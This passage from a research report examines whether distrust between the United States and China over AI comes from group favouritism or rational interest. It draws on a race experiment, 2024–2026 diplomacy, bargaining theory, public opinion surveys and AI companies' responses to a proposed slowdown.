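These models all assume that players calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

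The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher and that people with more appetite for risk would make more unsafe choices. The other player's last move mattered more. When a player had just chosen safely and was level in the race, her odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if her opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, and those who started with an unsafe choice were more likely to make unsafe choices later.

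Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

The experiment suggests how a small bias could have lasting effects. If a player makes an unsafe first move because she distrusts an outsider, the outsider is likely to respond in kind, which will seem to justify her distrust. The experiment did not test favouritism directly, because it did not vary whether the players belonged to the same group. Researchers could test it by rerunning the race and telling some players that their opponent is a compatriot and others that their opponent is a foreigner.

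## Is distrust between the United States and China favouritism or a fair reading of their interests?

Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have agreed on several small steps on AI while accusing each other of theft and containment. One explanation for their distrust is that states, like other groups, favour themselves. Another is that even unbiased governments would be wary, because each keeps secrets from the other and nobody can force either to honour a promise. The second explanation can account for most of what the two governments have accepted and refused. But bias may still affect how officials judge a rival's abilities and intentions, and diplomatic records contain little evidence either way.

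### From nuclear weapons to military AI

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls this a signed agreement, but it was a sentence that both governments put into their accounts of the meeting. It came with no means of checking compliance. The two governments had also held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025.

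The idea of an official dialogue on AI came up again when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the two presidents discussed it but did not formalise it.

On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The firms allegedly used distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to acquire some of that model's abilities cheaply. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless.

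Twelve days later, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two governments had established an AI dialogue. He said the United States had also proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. On the Chinese side, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

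Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match almost word for word. However, the American text, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text announces an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. But the Chinese government kept the usual term, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

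Berkowitz noted that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, as People's Daily Online reported in *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

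The Straits Times covered Bessent's speech of 10 November in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

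On 19 November, Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. But he also said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He defended a national approach and rejected any international governance of AI, Journal du Net reported in *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026).

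The two presidents met later that day. Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, gives the Chinese account of the meeting. According to it, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

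Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention this. The omission makes it harder to know what Xi accepted, though it does not necessarily mean that China rejects the point.

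Bessent's wording also changed, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". A drone that picked its own target in a minor skirmish might violate the first version but not the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

The dispute over chips continued. Bessent said the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was still the H200, which is in the second tier of the American company Nvidia's AI chips. He had seen few Chinese orders for it, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own supply. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

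### Each side's account of the obstacle

American officials complain that Chinese companies copy American work, and they say a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Trump argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and he has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Bessent said in November that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American lead was the best defence. Some people who want to slow AI down also fear a Chinese lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He wanted to keep the chip restrictions but accepted that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, which he called autocratic.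 Americans who doubt that an incident channel with China would work can cite 1999, when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Chinese officials complain that the United States uses AI policy to hold China back. The foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning fearmongering and "vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times compared his proposals to a Cold War playbook. China has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that American policy has shifted from governing innovation to winning a race. Xiao says this shift makes cooperation on safety politically difficult just when both countries need it,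 and cites China's policy documents on AI safety and its scientists' part in international discussions as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. George Chen, of the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem. Trump's speech in Shenzhen gives this complaint some support.

Both accounts refer to real events and leave out inconvenient ones. Xi has also urged his country to take the lead in AI, as Werbach points out, and the Chinese government objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. American officials who doubt that China would keep to strict rules belong to an administration that itself opposes such rules. Each side also presents its own moves as defensive. Americans, for example, describe the chip controls as a security measure, while Chinese commentators call them containment.

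### Distrust as a product of identity

In *Anarchy and Identity* (1995), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer gave the classic argument that group bias leads to rivalry between states. He drew on the minimal group experiments and social identity theory. If people compare their group with others and want it to come out ahead, then dividing the world into states is enough to make those states compete, even with no past quarrel. Mercer therefore doubted that states could learn to identify with one another and give up some of their rivalry. Other scholars had suggested this in reply to the many who explained the rivalry by the lack of a world government, which leaves each state to look after itself.

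A government that behaved as Mercer expected would resemble the boys in Tajfel's experiments who accepted fewer points for their own group to widen its lead over the other. It would care little that a safety agreement made its own citizens safer in absolute terms.

The later experiments with coin tosses and with paying to harm outsiders have weakened the basis of this argument, but the experiments on groups and accountable representatives support Mercer's step from individuals to states. Group identity alone cannot explain why American officials treat Britain and China so differently, because both are foreign states. The American and British safety institutes, for example, have tested models together.

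*Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) provides more direct evidence from parallel survey experiments with the American and Chinese publics. In a security dilemma, one country takes a step to defend itself, the other sees the step as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. The experiments found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both countries.

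Americans and Chinese people both saw the other country's defensive steps as threats, which makes it harder to blame the distrust entirely on one government's conduct. If only Americans had seen them this way, the reason might be something specific to Chinese behaviour or American politics. The shared pattern suggests that the rivalry itself encourages this reaction.

They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. It was less effective than scholars had supposed, and it could backfire when people saw the other side as a threat to their identity or goals. For instance, an American who imagines how a Chinese official sees the chip controls might become more sympathetic, or might conclude that the official is bound to retaliate.

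The experiments surveyed citizens, not the officials who conduct the talks. Earlier comparisons suggest that leaders are prone to many of the same errors of judgement, so the results are still relevant to them. But a security dilemma can arise without bias. A data centre that helps researchers design medicines can also help an army plan attacks, and even a fair-minded observer abroad may be unable to tell which use its owners intend.

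### Distrust as a product of interest

James Fearon explained how unbiased parties can fail to agree in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why they do not always find it. Each side has private information it has reason to misrepresent, and neither can commit to keeping a bargain once its circumstances change.

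Fearon's reasoning about war also applies to a race that uses up resources on both sides. Suppose leadership in AI is worth 100 points, and the United States has a 60% chance of winning it and China 40%. Racing uses up 10 points' worth of resources for the United States and 15 for China, so the United States can expect 50 points from racing and China 25. Any agreement that divides the 100 points so that the United States gets between 50 and 75 is better for both.

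Now suppose that each side is more confident. American officials put their country's chance of winning at 75%, and Chinese officials put theirs at 55%. The Americans expect 65 points from racing and the Chinese expect 40. Together they want at least 105 points, but there are only 100 to divide, so no agreement can satisfy both.

The United States and China could estimate their relative strength in AI differently without any bias, because each may know about strong models that it has not released. Neither has much reason to believe what the other says about its models, since each would get better terms in an agreement by appearing stronger than it is. Full disclosure might resolve the disagreement, but it would give away the secrets behind the models.

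Favouritism could produce the same figures. Officials who think too highly of their own engineers will overestimate their chance of winning, which would lead to the same deadlock in talks. A fair test of both countries' models should help distinguish the two causes, because unbiased officials' estimates would move closer together, while biased officials might find reasons to dismiss the result.

A commitment problem can block an agreement even when both sides have full information. Suppose the United States and China divide 100 points in each of two periods. By racing now, the United States can secure 70 points in each period, but both countries lose 10 points in the race, so the United States ends up with 130 and China with 50. If China could bind itself to leave the United States 70 points in each period without a race, the totals would be 140 and 60, and both would gain.

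But suppose American restraint would let China catch up and then hold the United States to 20 points in the second period. Even if China gave the United States all 100 points in the first period, the United States would get only 120 in total, less than the 130 it can get by racing. American officials would therefore refuse, although they bear China no ill will and both countries would have preferred the binding promise.

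Chinese officials face the same problem in reverse, because accepting a freeze that preserves the American lead would mean trusting future American governments not to use that lead to dictate new terms. They object to limits on catching up, as Fearon's theory would predict of any country in second place.

A weakness of Fearon's theory is that it is hard to disprove, because after almost any failed negotiation somebody can point to a secret that one side might have held or a promise it might have broken. The theory is more useful when it predicts which agreements will succeed or fail.

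### Testing both explanations against the record

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how officials will behave:

| Situation | If distrust comes mainly from identity | If distrust comes mainly from interest |
|---|---|---|
| **A deal helps both countries but the rival more** | Officials refuse it | Officials accept it unless the rival could later use its gains against them |
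| **Rivalry grows** | Cooperation shrinks on most subjects | Cooperation can grow where the shared danger grows |
| **Friendly countries propose similar rules** | Officials are more willing to accept | Officials still refuse if the rules cost as much |
| **Inspectors can check compliance** | Much of the distrust remains | Distrust falls |

None of the agreements between the two governments includes inspections, so the record provides no test of them. There is some evidence on the other points.

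The two governments drew closer on AI in the same months that their rivalry grew. They announced the dialogue less than three weeks after the American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying, and their presidents met three days after the new chip restrictions. If hostility between groups governed the relationship, talks on AI should have been among the first things to break down.

Interest explains the combination better. Mistaking an accident for an attack is more dangerous when the rivalry is more intense, so both governments have more reason to talk. Bessent and Xiao give nearly the same reason from opposite sides. Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and Xiao warns that governments may mistake a technical failure for hostile intent. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that the notification system requires the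 two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, but doesn't require them to trust each other first.

But the progress in the talks counts only against a strong version of the identity explanation. People with biases as modest as those in the 42-nation experiment can cooperate with foreigners much of the time. Presidents also like to have something to announce at a summit, and announcing a dialogue requires little of them.

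The steps the two governments have agreed on so far would do little harm to either if the other cheated. If Chinese officials never used the incident channel, for example, the United States would be roughly where it was before. A cap on the power of new models would put a government that kept it alone at a much greater disadvantage, and the official texts contain no such cap. Fearon's theory predicts this pattern. But a mildly biased government would also start with low-risk steps, because they require the least trust, so we cannot tell from the order of the steps whether a government is mildly biased or unbiased.

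The American attitude to other countries' proposals is more informative, because Trump's objections extend beyond Chinese ideas. In Shenzhen he opposed strict regulation in general, and his government had just declined to sign the Paris Call, whose supporters included France and Canada. It would be more natural to suspect favouritism if American officials had refused only what China proposed. Trump's main stated reasons are that regulation would stifle AI and help China overtake the United States, and both apply whoever drafts the rules.

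This comparison does not rule out all bias on the part of the United States. Someone who favours compatriots over all foreigners could reject French, Canadian and Chinese proposals alike. Trump's preference for national control over international governance may partly reflect that attitude. China did not sign the Paris Call either. Its reasons are harder to judge, because a government that calls for cooperation on safety may still object to particular terms.

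American policy on chips also looks more like calculation than simple hostility. Werbach observed in 2025 that the Trump administration wanted American chips and models to spread around the world, even to Chinese users, because it expected to gain influence and leverage. The United States sells China second-tier chips under licence and withholds the best ones, whereas a government that wanted China to lose for its own sake would have little reason to sell it any AI chips. The policy is still consistent with a concern for staying ahead, which Mercer traced to identity and Fearon's theory explains by what a rival could do with a lead.

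The warmth between the presidents is weak evidence for either explanation. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the two hugged in Shenzhen and Trump called Xi "my friend". This warmth may have helped keep the talks going, but it did not lead Trump to relax the chip controls, and Bessent praised his "very firm line" on them the next day. Chen suggested to Ng that both sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could show results and build trust. Farm sales would also help Trump politically after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

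Bias could enter more easily where officials judge hidden abilities or intentions. Bessent's remark that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips is one such estimate. He may have good intelligence, or he may underrate Chinese engineers. Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world combines evidence about the Chinese government with a prediction about what it would do. In the 2013 racing model, enmity makes developers take more risks whether it comes from prejudice or from a sound judgement of the rival.

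The copying accusation contains both kinds of claim. An American developer can search its own records for signs that a customer is collecting answers on a large scale to train another model. It is harder to establish whether Chinese officials knew about it, and the agencies said only that it was likely. The Chinese denial doesn't settle the question, because a government that had known would also have reason to call the charge groundless. Analysts could reduce the risk of bias by first assessing the records without knowing the customer's nationality, but Chinese officials would still have reason to doubt an assessment by their accusers.

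## Do publics reject AI rules that come from a rival?

Leaders who sign an agreement on AI have to defend it at home. In surveys, Americans and Chinese people each trust the other country's government least to handle AI. But most publics do not object to international rules as such, and Americans say they want tighter limits than their government has accepted. Public distrust seems more likely to affect who can write and enforce an agreement than to prevent one.

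### Trust in governments

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compared parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. An earlier account of the research, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), describes the surveys as measuring trust in these actors to lead global efforts on AI.

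Favouritism could explain why Americans and Chinese people each trust their own government more than the other, but unbiased people could also differ in this way. A Chinese citizen has good reason to expect Beijing to look after Chinese interests better than Washington would, and an American can reason the same way about Washington. The two publics could not both be right if the question were only which government is more reliable, but they may also be judging which one will look after their interests.

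Respondents who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of actors, including the rival. They may be more trusting in general, so persuading other people that AI is beneficial would not necessarily make those people trust a rival.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and asks a narrower question, namely whom people trust to regulate AI effectively. The rest gave no answer or were unsure:

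| | Americans who trust it | Americans who do not | Median of 25 countries, trust | Median of 25 countries, do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own country** | 44% | 47% | 55% | 32% |
| **European Union** | 43% | 40% | 53% | 34% |
| **United States** | 44% | 47% | 37% | 48% |
| **China** | 13% | 76% | 27% | 60% |

Americans trusted their own country only one percentage point more than the European Union, which is foreign but friendly, and they trusted China 30 points less. Almost all of the gap in trust between the United States and China therefore comes from distrust of China rather than a preference for compatriots. In the Bay Area experiment on nuclear cuts, most of the difference likewise came from Gorbachev's name, not Reagan's.

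People outside the rivalry between the United States and China can trust both powers. In Kenya and Nigeria, at least six in ten adults trusted the United States to regulate AI, and more people trusted China than distrusted it. People's general attitude to a country seems to matter more than whether the country is foreign. In Turkey, Pew Research Center found that 55% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view.

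A person's own government is not always an in-group either. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI, while around four in ten trusted the EU to do so. In the United States, which had a Republican president at the time, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted their country. Pew Research Center found that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people.

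### Who drafts the agreement

A person who distrusts China as a regulator might still accept a sensible proposal from it. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv tested this in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* with a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of a proposal to measure how much each one changes support. They surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024.

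Respondents compared pairs of proposals for an international AI agreement and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in four ways:

- The drafting was led by the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.
- Between 40 and 160 of the world's 195 countries would take part.
- Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
- The agreement covered AI risks in general or one problem, such as autonomous weapons, job losses or the misuse of personal data.

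The features varied independently, so proposals led by China were on average as broad and as strictly enforced as those led by the United States. Any systematic difference in support must therefore come from the leading country's name and what people inferred from it.

Respondents across the six countries preferred UN leadership. They also strongly preferred broad participation and supported some form of enforcement. The preference for UN leadership can be consistent with Li's finding that people trust their own government most to lead. An American might trust Washington most and still choose a UN draft because she expects more countries to join it.

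If a feature made no difference, respondents would choose proposals containing it half the time. In the charts for the United States and China, every feature falls between 40% and 60%, including leadership by the rival. So on average, Americans chose Chinese-led proposals at least 40% of the time, and Chinese respondents did the same for American-led ones.

Switching between the two leaders' names therefore made a difference of less than 20 percentage points in each country, compared with 46 points for Reagan and Gorbachev in the Bay Area study of reactive devaluation. But the studies used different measures. The pedestrians judged whether a single plan was fair, whereas Gallego and colleagues' respondents had to choose one of two proposals even if they disliked both, and they had three other features to consider.

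The experiment also predates Trump's return to office and the 2026 disputes over chips and copying. A Chinese-led proposal might get less support from Americans now.

### International rules in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a later conjoint experiment that named no rival. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of proposals each, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, had either governments or technology firms writing the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. This table gives the effect of each feature on a proposal's chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

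| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Governments rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| **United States** | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| **United Kingdom** | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| **Germany** | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| **Brazil** | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| **India** | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| **South Africa** | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |

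Chance could explain the safety effects in China and India, the effects of government authority in India and South Africa, and the effect of international rules in the United States.

In five of the seven countries, people preferred international rules. Romano and colleagues had found that people in all 42 nations they studied gave more money to compatriots, so this favouritism does not prevent people from wanting shared rules.

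The two exceptions are the leading AI powers, the United States and China. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents chose national proposals about 52% of the time and international ones about 48%. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with findings on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. A country with a strong AI industry gives up more by sharing control of the rules, while one without such an industry may gain a say in them that it would otherwise lack. If favouritism were equally strong everywhere, it could not explain why only these two publics failed to prefer international rules.

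Based on the combined effects in the researchers' model, Americans would choose a safety agreement written internationally by governments about 60% of the time, and Chinese respondents would choose it about 54% of the time. Both figures are averages over all the alternatives a respondent might see. Chinese respondents prefer national rules, but less strongly than they prefer rules written by governments.

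Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The least popular combination, national rules written by firms to promote innovation, would score about 4.5 across the seven countries combined, still above the midpoint of 4. This suggests that people were choosing among rules they could mostly accept. Even respondents with nationalist attitudes were roughly indifferent between national and international rules, while internationalists clearly preferred international ones.

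However, the survey described international rules only as "agreed internationally by many countries". American respondents may have imagined Britain and Canada, and might have answered differently if the text had named China. The measured effects may also be slightly too small, because about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention test and the preferences were a little stronger among those who passed.

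### Leading the race and sharing control

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want oversight of the technology. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% gave at least a 6 to the importance of American leadership in AI, 72% to how concerned they would be if China led, and 78% to the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems.

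The researchers then asked people whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

Sargent and colleagues treat this as evidence that Americans regard international oversight as legitimate. But a partnership between Washington and an American company involves no foreigners, so only part of this group favoured international control. Running an AI system is also different from inspecting one. The most common single answer was "none of the above", which the researchers read as having no opinion. People who trust none of the institutions listed could also have chosen it.

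In the survey, fear of China went with more trust in American institutions but not with a clear rejection of international ones. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who was five points more concerned about Chinese leadership had about twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". This concern had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership, but people who thought monitoring was more important were considerably more likely to choose that option.

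People can distrust China even if they rate its technology highly. In 2026, the London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that a clear majority in each of 11 countries thought China was ahead of the United States. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share as at least 40% in Canada, Britain and France, so in some countries this may have been only the most common answer rather than a majority.

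People trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japan's and then, just behind, America's. Some people strongly trusted Chinese models, while others strongly distrusted them.

Stated trust can be a poor predictor of behaviour. Most respondents who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Distrust may not stop people from accepting a foreign proposal for AI rules either, although a country cannot drop a treaty as easily as a person can change chatbots.

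It is unclear whether Americans think the United States or China is leading the AI race. In the Public First poll, 51% said the United States was leading and 24% said China was, according to Futurism. In the same month, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported 12% for the United States and 36% for China. Pew also let people answer that the two were equal, which 18% did, but this alone cannot explain such a large difference. Many people probably have no settled view, so question wording and the choice of sample have a large effect. Neither poll is a safe basis for concluding that the public is overconfident or alarmed.

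### Safety against the lead over China

The polls also differ on what Americans would give up for safety. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead in AI. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

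A Politico poll in September was less clear. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead. The wording may explain some of the difference between the polls, because a person can support stricter rules without thinking they will slow anything down.

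Both questions concern restraint by the United States alone. An agreement would require China to slow down too, which should make it more attractive to people who worry about falling behind, provided they expect China to comply. In an older poll by the campaign group America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI development. The figure was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats.

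Of the surveys, that poll comes closest to measuring the trust that an assurance game requires. But it did not specify whether inspectors would check compliance, and a person who distrusts an unchecked promise may still accept one that inspectors can verify.

### Republicans and Democrats

Party loyalty can produce the same bias as nationality. In *Political Ideology, Trust, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Tybur and colleagues (2018) studied 362 people before the 2012 American presidential election and 366 after it. Republicans and Democrats both cooperated more with a partner from their own party. Their expectation that members of their own party were more likely to cooperate explained the difference, as the theory of bounded generalised reciprocity predicts. Liberals and conservatives did not differ in how much they cooperated overall.

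Voters have so far shown little of this rivalry over AI safety. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Supporters of both parties shared the concern, and few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

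The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that Democrats and Republicans were less divided over AI regulation than over the other issues it asked about. In each party, 22% said Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled AI regulation about as well as he had. The centre suggests the issue may be too new for the parties to have established positions on it.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) goes further and calls partisan differences negligible. The institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters found that Democrats and Republicans differed by two to six percentage points on the main safety questions. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute has a stake in this result, because it describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need"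 for oversight of AI (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026), and it has a sister organisation that campaigns for such policies.

Each party made up only about a third of the sample, so chance could produce gaps of this size and there may be no real difference. The overall level of support is less certain. In one question, 78% chose mandatory standards and 8% chose no regulation, but the first option described the disasters that standards would prevent, while the second placed all responsibility on users. The institute asked about oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

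The parties differ more on how to treat other countries. In the same poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware, the widest party gap in the study. Democrats were more supportive of international coordination. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. An agreement with China could therefore divide voters who would support the same safety tests at home.

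Which president signs a deal could also matter. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Many Democrats might distrust terms he negotiated, as Israeli hawks distrusted a plan from their own dovish government. But his supporters might accept a deal with China from him that they would reject from a Democrat.

### How much leaders could sign

The clearest case of the American public being willing to go further than its government is a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without human control. The United States government had opposed such a ban. In the summer of 2025, University of Maryland researchers asked 1,202 Americans about a treaty that an international agency would enforce. Respondents first read arguments on both sides, including the warning that enemies could gain the upper hand by using the weapons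 anyway. Most found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74% supported the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, as Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary poll because respondents had to consider the danger that a rival would cheat. Still, support had fallen from 81% the year before, and a real campaign against a treaty would last longer than a survey and have the support of party leaders.

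American voters would probably also accept mandatory safety standards at home, with or without an agreement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Public pressure therefore cannot explain Trump's opposition to strict regulation in Shenzhen. Officials who say voters would not tolerate international rules may be mistaken, as were the American foreign policy elites who thought the public more isolationist than it was.

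People with more influence may put less weight on AI safety than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs with respondents who had none of these advantages. The privileged group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, but the two groups did not differ significantly on international rules. If the people around a government resemble the privileged group, they may underestimate how much caution voters want.

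It is harder to say how much the Chinese public limits its leaders. Chinese respondents only slightly prefer national rules, and some may have hesitated to express doubts about their government in a survey. Students at elite Chinese universities leaned towards the view that safe AI requires cooperation with the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, but they also ranked AI as the least likely of the possible causes of human extinction. They may see cooperation as sensible without thinking it urgent.

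Leaders in both countries would probably face the least public opposition to an agreement that many countries join, that neither rival drafts alone and that an outside body enforces. Americans would be much less likely to accept one that relied on China's word. Even where the public would support an agreement, it may not press for one, because respondents can approve of a treaty in a poll without giving anything up, and then vote on prices or jobs. In the October poll, about as many Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers from AI as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

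## Do AI developers treat one another, and outside overseers, as out-groups?

Even if voters accepted a safety agreement, AI companies would have to carry it out, often alongside competitors and with outsiders checking their work. No experiment has measured in-group favouritism among these companies. The evidence comes from how the companies and their critics behave, and profit, secrecy or law can explain most of that behaviour. Favouritism may matter most in developers' belief that they would handle powerful AI more safely than their rivals, and researchers could test this.

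### A rival's proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier, but his company makes its money selling the chips AI developers use to train and run their models.

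The quick agreement is weak evidence against a strong form of reactive devaluation, in which executives would reject the idea because a competitor had proposed it. The evidence is weak because agreeing required little sacrifice. Parekh describes the companies as asking the government to enforce the slowdown on everyone, so none of them had offered to slow down alone. They may also have had a legal reason to involve the government, since competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. A better test of favouritism would be whether a company would delay a finished model under a rule that a rival had drafted.

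Many employees had joined with people at rival companies before their bosses did. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that more than 1,000 AI workers, including Amodei, backed a call for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. By late July the list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. A shared profession or a shared worry seems to have mattered more to these people than their employer, at least when signing a statement.

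### The belief that rivals are less careful

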